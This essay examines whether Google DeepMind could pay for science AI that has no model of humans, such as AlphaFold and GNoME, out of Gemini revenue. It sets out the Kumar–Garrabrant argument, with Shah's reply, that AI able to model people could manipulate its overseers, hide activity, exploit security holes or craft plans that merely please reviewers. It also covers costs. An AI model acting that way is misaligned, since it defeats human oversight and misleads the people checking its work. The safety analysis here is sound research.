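# Paying for restricted science AI with general-assistant revenue inside one company

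## Restricted science systems and the proposal to fund them from an assistant

A restricted science system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose training data and tasks are limited to a scientific or engineering field, so that it has no means of modelling people. Researchers often cite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, as an example. "Restricted" refers to what the system learns, not who can use it. A restricted science system may be open to the public, and limiting a chatbot to a few testers does not make it restricted in this sense.

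A general assistant is close to the opposite of a restricted science system. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude learned from huge amounts of human writing, and their makers sell them to help people with almost any task. That work requires a human model, meaning whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want or do. An assistant that can draft a soothing reply to an angry customer has a human model, and so does a much cruder program that predicts only whether a person will approve of an outcome.

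Some AI safety researchers suspect that very capable systems would be less dangerous if they had no model of humans. Such systems would be hard to fund, because most of what customers want from AI involves people in some way. A single company could sell an assistant and spend part of the income on science systems restricted in this way. Google DeepMind is the natural case to examine because it already builds an assistant and a range of science systems.

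### The case for leaving people out

The usual source for the safety argument is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking, which would be far more powerful than AlphaFold. They asked their colleagues to put more effort into designs that work without human models.

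Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about manipulation. Suppose a developer's mistake leads a powerful system to pursue something nobody intended. To do serious harm, the system would probably have to get past the people in charge of it, whether by concealing its activity, finding a security hole they had overlooked or talking them into something. A good psychological model of those people would make all of this much easier. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small error in a system that predicts people accurately could yield one that uses those predictions against them, whereas a system that knows only about proteins would have to change much more before it could manipulate anyone.

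They also argue that human models make a system's work harder to check. Their example is an AGI that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first try it on made-up data, and the plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. If the system knows about transit but nothing about its reviewers, the plans most likely look good because they are good. But if it also knows what reviewers tend to approve of, the plans may look good because they suit the reviewers.

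An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be. If half of all candidate plans are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, a plan that passes is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system then learns the reviewers' tastes, so that 60% of bad plans also pass, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, even though the reviewers are working as carefully as before. Their review is no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of studying the subject, so that higher marks become weaker evidence of what the student knows.

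Leaving information about people out of the system does not completely remove the risk of plans that fool their reviewers. Developers who reject a flawed plan, adjust the system and try again are also selecting for plans that fool them. The essay treats this as the weaker pressure because it acts only when somebody reviews and rebuilds, while a system with a human model can optimise for approval the whole time it is working. The essay also raises lesser concerns, including that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

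By 2021 Garrabrant had come to base the case for the restriction mainly on an argument the essay left out. He thought that after a couple of decades of hard research, an overseer inspecting a system's internal workings might be able to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, but distinguishing honest from manipulative thinking about people looked hopeless to him. He therefore wanted to keep the system from thinking about people at all. This is arguably a better argument than the original one, since it gives a developer something definite to look for.

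*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a concrete version of the idea called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting what goes on inside a neural network) to make sure that it considers nothing else. The overview notes that such a model could still build a second model that isn't restricted in this way. STEM AI is easy to confuse with "Scientist AI", the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but that plan removes goals and freedom of action, not knowledge of people. A Scientist AI has to distinguish what is true from what people say, since they may be lying or mistaken, and it can hardly do so without knowing something about them.

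Kumar and Garrabrant concede that someone has to turn a human wish into a task with no human in it, and that they do not know how to do this reliably for complicated wishes. Even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever set it, so real systems can only approach the ideal of "no human model" to different degrees. They also grant that a machine that could prove any theorem, or assemble any object atom by atom, would not obviously lead to a good future by itself. They advise developers to decide early in any design whether human modelling is a good idea, and then to do it either very well or not at all. A company that models humans in its assistant while avoiding human models in its science system is hard to reconcile with that advice.

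### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued the other side, at greatest length in a conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. He agreed that a system which models people is closer to manipulating them, and that some tasks encourage such modelling far more than others. He also preferred that developers push AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. But he disagreed about what a developer gives up by keeping a system from modelling people.

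How much a restricted science system learns about people depends mainly on how they supervise its training. They can give feedback on its results, such as whether a predicted structure matches the real protein, or on the reasoning that led to them. Feedback on results can carry almost no information about people, but nobody has a clear standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on human judgement, so a system trained on feedback about its reasoning will learn something about its overseers. Garrabrant pressed this point, and Shah agreed, saying he had not fully appreciated it before. Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted to making up, and that it would add perhaps 1% to the human information already in a sales system.

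Garrabrant and Shah agreed about the leak but disagreed about how to respond. Garrabrant saw it as a reason to find out how far developers could get without that kind of oversight. Shah thought the benefits of oversight outweighed the leak. If people score only a system's answers and leave it to discover how to reason, it may end up reasoning in ways that nobody understands or would endorse, and its overseers would be slow to find out. Taking into account whether each approach could work at all, he rated the one with human oversight as more than a hundred times more likely to succeed.

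He also worried about scale. He would mostly accept the safety case for a restricted system somewhat smarter than people, because it could hardly trick people without knowing about them. A vastly smarter system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the humans who control those resources, and it might learn quickly.

The reply is a stronger objection for some systems than for others. A protein predictor loses little without oversight of its reasoning, because experimentalists can check its predictions against measured protein shapes. Shah himself offered AlphaFold as proof that superhuman scientific work is possible without human models. But he would have bet against anyone training a good general scientific reasoner that way, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier than learning it from scratch. Losing oversight would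 be serious for such a reasoner. The restriction is therefore easiest to defend for narrow tools like AlphaFold, which are far from the AGI that the 2019 essay warned about.

### Who would pay

A system that knows nothing about people is also hard to sell. Shah objected that the most useful systems will be the ones that learn the most about what humans want, and customers pay roughly for usefulness. Office work, teaching, customer service and advertising all involve people. Even *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which treats STEM AI with some sympathy, counts its narrow range of uses among its biggest problems, though it allows that a purely scientific problem such as protein folding could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Some investors are betting on such gains. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* reports that Isomorphic Labs,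 a drug-design company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in its latest funding round. But that money is a bet on future medicines, and a developer of restricted systems for climate science or pure mathematics could not count on similar funding.

A hybrid developer is one company, or a group under common control, that builds both restricted science systems and a general assistant. Under the proposal, it would spend some of the assistant's revenue on the science. Economists call this a cross-subsidy when the revenue covers costs that the science adds and does not earn back. The science teams may also save money by using computers, software and specialists that the company needs for its assistant anyway.

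Those savings could cause trouble, because the cheapest way to build a new science system may be to start from the assistant's weights, the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour. These weights contain everything the assistant has learned about people. A company can fund science from assistant revenue without sharing weights, but it will have an ongoing financial reason to share them.

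### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for more than half a billion dollars, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI team in its research division, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In a message to staff published the same day, Hassabis promised products for billions of people alongside advances in science (Google DeepMind, 2023). The combined unit makes Gemini, AlphaFold, the materials-discovery system GNoME and AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, runs on Gemini's language models, according to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit*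 (2026). In August 2026 Hassabis became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and handed daily management of the unit to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

None of this began as a plan to withhold information about people from AI. A brief search found nobody who has proposed the funding arrangement as a safety measure, which is only weak evidence that nobody has. For now, it is best treated as an interpretation of what DeepMind happens to do. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* contains the closest idea in the safety literature, but there the funding runs in the opposite direction. The gains from STEM AI come first and might then pay for heavy investment in making more general systems safe.

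DeepMind's stated purpose also weighs against the restriction. "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else," Hassabis says in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Under that plan, the company builds general AI first and then uses it for science. Once a general model does the science better, a company with this aim has no obvious reason to keep a model of humans out of its science systems, and good reason to let the two lines of work merge.

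Two questions remain about the hybrid developer. The first is whether selling an assistant makes restricted science systems affordable, and whether the company would keep funding them when it needs the same money, staff and computers for the assistant. The second is whether, if the funding continues, the science systems would still lack knowledge of people despite sharing so much with a product built to understand people.

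## Which Google DeepMind science systems are restricted

Google DeepMind has built about a dozen science systems, and their names don't reliably show which ones are restricted. AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve have similar names, but AlphaFold was trained only on molecular data, while AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini, a general-purpose model. This section identifies the restricted systems that an assistant's revenue could pay for.

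Whether a Google DeepMind science system is restricted depends on what data it learned from, what it can output, and whether it contains a general language model, meaning one trained on a broad mass of human writing. The training data matter most, because a system can hardly acquire a human model from data that contain nothing about how people think or behave. The output matters because a program that can return only the positions of atoms has no way to persuade anyone. A system that contains a general language model also contains a human model, even if its task is narrow.

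### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that about 100,000 proteins had known shapes, compared with billions of known sequences. Their program, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

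AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. This table, called a multiple sequence alignment, contains clues about the protein's shape. If a change at position 20 usually comes with a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. Accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. If laboratories have already measured the shape of a similar protein, AlphaFold 2 can also use that shape as a template.

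The alignment then goes into a part of the network called the Evoformer, which keeps a second table containing the network's current estimate of how each pair of positions relates in space. Over 48 successive blocks, the Evoformer uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table, and uses the pair table to adjust how it weighs the alignment. The distances between positions constrain one another. If positions A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The Evoformer therefore adjusts its entries in triangles, using two sides to correct the third.

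Next, a structure module turns these tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them step by step until they form a backbone. It then predicts the angles of the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and gives each part of the structure a confidence score. The whole network runs several times, taking its own output as an extra input, which makes the result noticeably more accurate.

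AlphaFold 2 was the most accurate method at CASP14, a blind contest in 2020 in which teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet made public. Its median error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold learned only from molecular data. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, then trained a fresh network on a mixture of the measured structures and the confident predictions. They borrowed only a training exercise from language research. They hid random amino acids in the alignment and had the network fill them in, much as Google's language model BERT learned from sentences with missing words. The network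 did this exercise while it learned to predict structures, with no earlier round of training on text.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson, Adler and colleagues extended the method to nearly every kind of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, including DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. A user enters the sequences and, for any small molecule, a line of characters that encodes its structure. AlphaFold 3 relies much less on the alignment, which passes through only four blocks. The pairformer, a simpler successor to the Evoformer, then does most of the processing of the pair table.

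The bigger change is in the final stage, where AlphaFold 3 produces its coordinates by diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. In training, the developers add random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover them. It learns local chemistry from light noise and the overall arrangement from heavy noise. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Different random starts give different predictions, so the standard procedure generates 25 and keeps the one with the highest confidence. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, AlphaFold 3 clearly beat older docking programs, even though those programs had information from the solved structure that AlphaFold 3 did not.

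Diffusion sometimes causes the network to produce ordered structure for stretches of protein that have none. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, since the earlier program represented such stretches as long loose loops. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. It leaves the restriction intact here because the earlier program was also trained only on proteins. AlphaFold 3 still gets the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases on the same benchmark. A chemist can check for handedness errors mechanically, and the network usually assigns very low confidence to the regions where it produces false structure. Both kinds of error are about molecules, and nothing in the training rewards the network for hiding them from a reader.

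Both versions are therefore restricted by their data and output. The data still contains faint traces of people, as Kumar and Garrabrant conceded it would in any real system. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, and what appears there depends partly on which proteins researchers chose to study. But a bias towards popular proteins carries far less information about people than a model would need to predict what a reviewer wants to hear.

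### GNoME

GNoME searches for new, stable inorganic crystals. Inorganic crystals include materials for batteries, solar panels and microchips. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known materials. Physicists can estimate the energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, but the calculation is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to choose which crystals to run it on.

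GNoME makes most of its candidates by modifying known crystals. It swaps one element for another that tends to occupy similar positions, or replaces only some of an element's atoms, which allows arrangements that a complete swap would miss. These swaps produced more than a billion candidates over the project. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of their 381,000 final discoveries to partial swaps. GNoME can also start from a chemical formula alone. If a network predicts that the formula is promising, the software tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

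A graph network then filters the candidate crystals. It represents each crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and a link between any two atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. At first, each node records only its atom's element. The network updates every node with information from its neighbours over several rounds, then predicts the crystal's energy. One network can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar crystal, so GNoME runs ten and takes the median of their predictions.

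DFT calculations then check the predictions for crystals that pass the filter, and the results become training data for the next version of the network. Newly confirmed crystals also become starting points for more swaps. Merchant and colleagues repeated this loop six times. At the start, fewer than 6% of the crystals that the network picked were stable, and by the end more than 80% were. Finding 1,000 stable crystals takes about 16,700 DFT calculations at a 6% success rate and 1,250 at 80%.

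Researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals before GNoME added 381,000. The new crystals are stable according to calculations, but nobody has made most of them. Other laboratories had independently made 736 by the time the paper appeared, and calculations with a more exacting form of DFT still supported 84% of the discoveries with two or three elements. Some will drop off the list as researchers find more stable alternatives, just as GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 earlier entries.

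GNoME is arguably even more restricted than AlphaFold. Its first network learned from about 69,000 catalogued materials, and later ones learned from physics calculations using density functional theory (DFT). Nobody grades its reasoning, and the DFT results don't depend on human opinion. This is the kind of feedback on results that Garrabrant hoped developers could rely on. Merchant and colleagues write that materials scientists can keep generating data, in contrast to the situation in language and vision. A restricted system in this field therefore doesn't need to use human text when the existing measurements run out.

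### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs, and through them it can find new mathematical objects or better ways of running a machine. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user must supply a program that already works, however badly, and mark the parts that may change. The user must also supply an evaluator, which is separate code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. For example, if a mathematician wants the largest possible network of points with a certain property, the evaluator runs the candidate to produce a network, checks the property and returns the network's size. The user also describes the problem in ordinary language, which helps convey the user's intent to the model, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

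The system then repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other good programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and a set of instructions. The user can add equations or research papers.
3. Gemini replies with edits to the parent program. Each edit gives a passage of code to find and the code to put in its place.
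4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program, often with easy tests first so that weak programs drop out early.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database. High scorers are more likely to return in later prompts, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too soon.

Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster model, to supply many suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro, the more capable one, to supply occasional better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model producing mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. The process improves the stock of programs and the prompts but does not change Gemini's weights.

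AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that specialised in matrix multiplication, had improved on the 4 × 4 case only in binary arithmetic, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve, a more general system, was also applied to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%.

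On any one run, AlphaEvolve's task is narrow. It works only on problems where code can score the answer, which excludes any that need a person to carry out an experiment. Persuasive arguments from Gemini don't affect whether a program passes the evaluator. This removes much of the danger in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, because the evaluator is code and has no tastes to appeal to.

AlphaEvolve contains Gemini, a broad model, and relies on that breadth. A sample prompt in the paper opens with "Act as an expert software developer", which works only because Gemini has learned how expert developers write and solve problems. A system without a model of people could do little with that instruction or with a user's description of what they want.

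Human judgement can also affect the scores. Some goals, such as keeping a program simple, are hard to express in code, so Novikov and colleagues allow a language model to grade the candidates on them. The grade then reflects what that model has learned about people's idea of simplicity, and Gemini is likely to be good at producing programs that fit it. Users also revise their evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints they needed to steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Presumably some of those discoveries began with a program that scored well for the wrong reason. Fixing such a fault and searching again also selects for faults that the user can't see, which is the weaker pressure described in the 2019 essay.

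The programs AlphaEvolve writes can also do things that its evaluator never tests, and their scores don't reflect those things. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, hundreds of lines long and in any programming language, and people then run the result.

DeepMind could in principle run AlphaEvolve on a more restricted model, because the design works with any language model that writes code. But a comparison with its predecessor, FunSearch, suggests that the results might be worse. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from small language models to evolve functions of at most 20 lines or so, and it gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, and its results improve with better models. A model trained only on code would have to compete with the newest Gemini. It also wouldn't be fully restricted, since code is full of comments and error messages that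 people wrote for other people.

AlphaEvolve's loop can also be used outside science, since an evaluator could score, for example, how many people click on an advertisement. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, give planning delivery networks as an example of a problem it could help with. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, report that the chemical company BASF uses it on supply chains and the payments company Klarna uses it to improve its machine-learning models. Google also uses it to make its own computing more efficient.

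### Genomes, weather, proofs and hypotheses

AlphaGenome is a restricted system even though much of its data comes from humans. It takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts molecular measurements, such as how active the genes in it will be in a particular kind of cell. It learned from laboratory measurements of human and mouse cells and contains no language model. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) describes it as a tool for understanding how variation in DNA shapes biology and disease. AlphaGenome's knowledge of human bodies is allowed because the restriction concerns human minds, and the activity of a gene in someone's liver can't be used to infer what that person believes. A similar model trained to link DNA to personality or behaviour would be harder to classify, but AlphaGenome predicts only molecular measurements.

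WeatherNext, a family of forecasting models, is an easier case. The models learn from decades of past weather to predict future weather, again with no language model inside. The US National Hurricane Center already uses them for its cyclone forecasts (Kohli and Lue, 2025, *Google DeepMind & DOE Partner on Genesis*). Google DeepMind's *Science* lists several more systems with equally narrow jobs, including AlphaQubit, which identifies errors inside quantum computers, and a controller for the hot plasma in fusion reactors. AlphaEvolve shows that a narrow job doesn't guarantee narrow training, but a plasma controller probably doesn't need to learn from human writing.

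The mathematics systems are harder to classify, because a system can "use Gemini" in several ways. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It learned largely by trial and error, earning a reward whenever Lean accepted a proof. This required a huge supply of problems in Lean, but mathematicians write most problems in ordinary language, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate around a million of them. Gemini helped prepare the training material but does not run inside the prover. The prover has its own smaller language model, which was first trained on code and mathematical text. That model could have picked up some knowledge of people from the text, though far less than Gemini has.

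AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model, which suggests an extra point or line to draw, with a program that uses fixed rules to work out what follows. DeepMind described the language model as based on Gemini but trained it from scratch on computer-generated geometry problems. The model therefore shares Gemini's design but not its weights. A network's design alone contains no facts about people, so AlphaGeometry 2 is much closer to AlphaFold than to AlphaEvolve in how restricted it is.

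Co-Scientist is at the other end of the scale. Kohli and Lue call it a virtual scientific collaborator built on Gemini. A scientist describes a research problem, and a group of Gemini agents (copies of the model with different jobs) search the literature, propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament to produce a written proposal. Every stage depends on human language, and the agents judge one another's arguments much as human reviewers would. The tournament therefore favours proposals that sound convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant had this worry about a system that has information about its reviewers.

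Laboratory experiments can check Co-Scientist's proposals, and they have supported some of them, including its suggestions of existing drugs for treating liver fibrosis. But experiments are slow, and a laboratory can test only a few of the proposals that a group of agents can write. Someone still has to choose which ones to test based on how they read.

### From dedicated systems to Gemini

DeepMind's recent work has moved towards less restricted systems. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, shows this change. In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's six problems, which people had translated into formal language. AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. One solution took three days, whereas students get two sessions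 of four and a half hours.

A year later DeepMind used a single general model, Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on a problem and explores several approaches at once. It read the 2025 problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold.

The switch also changed how proofs are checked. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whereas a proof in English needs a human grader. Olympiad graders are experts with a detailed marking scheme, so they are likely to catch a mistake in a two-page proof. Losing the mechanical check would matter much more for a research proof that only a handful of people can follow. But a general model can write Lean too, so mathematicians can have machine-checked proofs without restricting the system that writes them.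 This weakens the case for restriction in mathematics, where machine checking is most practical.

In 2026 Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, and Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research, introduced a collection of tools called Gemini for Science. They wrote that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents". This is a clear statement of where two of the people in charge expect progress to come from, although they made it while launching a product, and the same announcement credits AlphaFold, a specialized model, with helping more than 3 million researchers.

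The collection has three experimental tools. Hypothesis Generation builds on Co-Scientist. Computational Discovery combines AlphaEvolve with a related system, Empirical Research Assistance, to write and score thousands of versions of a piece of code for problems such as solar forecasting or the spread of disease. Literature Insights uses NotebookLM, Google's assistant for working with documents, to search scientific papers and arrange their results in tables. Google launched the three tools alongside Science Skills, a bundle that connects an AI agent to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database of predicted structures and AlphaGenome.

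The Science Skills bundle makes the restricted systems tools for a general agent. AlphaFold's weights contain no more about people than before, but the scientist now works through an agent that has a human model and decides which predictions to look up, how to interpret them and what to report. Kohli and Matias say their team used the bundle to finish in minutes an analysis of a rare genetic disease that normally takes hours. The time saved is a strong reason to use the agent, but a scientist who wants the safety benefit of a restricted system has to consult AlphaFold directly and interpret the result without the agent.

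DeepMind has continued to make models for single fields. In 2025 it released AlphaGenome, a new generation of WeatherNext, and AlphaEarth Foundations, which combines satellite images and other observations into a detailed map of the planet. In 2026 its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE. When Google offered its science tools to researchers in a US government programme in July 2026, Kohli and Narain listed AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome, WeatherNext and AlphaEarth Foundations as separate models alongside AlphaEvolve. All four names date from 2025 or earlier, so the list is good evidence that DeepMind still maintains these models but weaker evidence that it is still starting new ones.

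DeepMind's approach seems to depend on the kind of problem. It still builds dedicated models where there are plenty of measurements to learn from and the answer is a shape, an energy or a forecast. For proofs, code and hypotheses, which call for open-ended reasoning, it has largely turned to Gemini. That fits Shah's bet that a good general scientific reasoner won't be built without human models. If Gemini's revenue pays for restricted science at DeepMind today, it pays for a set of specialised predictors, since most of the newer reasoning tools already run on Gemini.

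The table below runs from the most restricted systems to the least.

| System | What it learned from | What it outputs | General language model inside? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | Catalogued crystals and physics calculations | The energy of a crystal | No | Restricted |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein sequences and structures | Atomic coordinates and confidence scores | No | Restricted |
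| AlphaFold 3 | Sequences and structures of proteins and other molecules | Atomic coordinates and confidence scores | No | Restricted |
| WeatherNext | Past weather | Weather forecasts | No | Restricted |
| AlphaGenome | DNA and measurements of human and mouse cells | Gene activity and other molecular predictions | No | Restricted |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Computer-generated geometry problems | Geometry proofs | No, though its own language model shares Gemini's design | Nearly restricted |
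| AlphaProof | Code, mathematical text and problems that Gemini translated | Proofs in Lean | No, but it has a smaller language model of its own | Partly restricted |
| AlphaEvolve | Whatever Gemini learned from | Computer programs | Yes, Gemini | Narrow task, unrestricted model |
| Co-Scientist | Whatever Gemini learned from | Written hypotheses and research proposals | Yes, Gemini | Unrestricted |
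| Gemini Deep Think | Human writing on all subjects | Text, including proofs | Yes, it is one | Unrestricted |

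## What the science systems cost and who pays

Restricted science systems like AlphaFold are cheap to train. Developers spend most of their money for these systems on staff, and governments and universities have already paid for much of the data. DeepMind doesn't publish budgets for its science systems, so the costs below are estimates based on the hardware and training times its researchers reported and on assumed prices.

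### Training

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 64 TPU v3 chips, which Google designed for AI and which have two cores each. The main round of training took about a week and a final round took four more days, for a total of 64 × 11 × 24, or about 16,900 chip-hours. Cloud companies have typically rented out similar chips for $2 to $4 an hour. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $51,000. The team had to train twice, because an earlier network predicted the extra structures used to train the final one, so $100,000 is a fairer estimate.

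AlphaFold 3 cost more. Abramson and colleagues used 256 Nvidia A100 graphics chips for about 20 days, which costs roughly $370,000 at the same rate. GraphCast, a 2023 DeepMind forecasting model that preceded WeatherNext, used 32 of Google's chips for about four weeks, at a cost of about $65,000.

GNoME's largest computing cost was probably physics calculations, not training its networks. The project found 2.2 million crystals that were stable relative to those in earlier catalogues, and 381,000 of them stayed on the final list. All 2.2 million needed a density functional theory (DFT) calculation. Allowing for candidates that failed, 3 million calculations is a cautious guess. If each took 100 processor-hours at 3 cents an hour, the total would be $9 million. The time per calculation is an assumption, and the true cost could be several times larger or smaller.

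An assistant costs far more to train than a science system. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing to train Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, cost $191 million at cloud rental prices, about 500 times the estimate for AlphaFold 3, which came out five months later. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that pace has held, a flagship model in late 2026 costs around $2 billion to train.

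Rental prices overstate what Google pays to run its own chips. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of Gemini Ultra at about $30 million when counting only electricity and wear on the hardware, and AlphaFold's costs would shrink in much the same way. But the rental price is the better guide when chips are scarce, because Google can't rent a chip to a customer while using it to train a science model. Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had more demand for its models than it could serve.

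The AlphaFold and GraphCast estimates also leave out the versions that researchers trained and discarded. If those trial runs used 20 times as much computing as the final run, AlphaFold 3 would still have cost less than $8 million.

The low estimates here apply only to narrow predictors. A restricted system that could reason about science in general would probably be much more expensive. Shah expected such a system to be far harder to train without human writing. It might need as much computing as an assistant or more, which would make it thousands of times more expensive than AlphaFold 3.

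### Staff, data, laboratories and release

People cost much more than chips. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026). Share awards made up about £168 million of the total and ordinary pay about £87 million (Világgazdaság, *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban*, 2026).

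The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, though presumably not all of them worked on it full time. If a science system takes 20 people two years, the team would cost about £92 million at OpenAI's London rates, or £32 million without the share awards. DeepMind surely paid less when it built AlphaFold 2, before the current competition for AI researchers, but a company starting a similar project today would have to compete with OpenAI's offers. Even £32 million is far more than the few million dollars that trial runs might add.

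AlphaFold's data would have cost even more if DeepMind had needed to pay for it. Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner* (2026) reports that DeepMind used 150,000 measured structures. The organisation that runs the US part of the Protein Data Bank has estimated that redoing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average, which implies a replacement cost of about $15 billion. Public funders had paid for most of this work over several decades, and DeepMind downloaded the results for free.

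AlphaFold is therefore a poor guide to costs in fields that have no such archive. GNoME could produce its own data because physicists know how to calculate the energy of a crystal. A developer who wanted to predict how thousands of new materials age in sunlight might first have to pay for experiments, which could easily cost more than the staff.

Laboratory checks have also been cheap for DeepMind so far, because other laboratories measured the CASP14 proteins and made the 736 GNoME crystals. If DeepMind had to measure 1,000 protein structures itself, it would pay about $100 million at the archive's average cost per structure. It is now taking on some of this work through its partnership with the British government, which includes an automated research laboratory in the UK. DeepMind has not said how much the laboratory will cost.

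Giving a system away can cost more than training it. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published AlphaFold predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. Jumper and colleagues reported that one prediction for a protein of ordinary length takes about a minute on a single graphics chip. At that rate, 200 million predictions would take 3.3 million chip-hours and cost $10 million at $3 an hour, about 100 times the cost of training the network. Searching for related sequences, storing the results and running the website would add to that. Google may have used otherwise idle chips, which would make the real cost lower.

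The table shows rough costs for these items and who has paid for them.

| Item | Rough cost | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaFold 2 | $100,000 | Google |
| Training AlphaFold 3 | $370,000, or up to $8 million with trial runs | Google |
| GNoME's physics calculations | $9 million | Google |
| Staff for one system, 20 people for two years | £32 million to £92 million | Google |
| Predictions for 200 million proteins | $10 million | Google |
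| Measured protein structures | $15 billion to replace | Mostly governments and charities |
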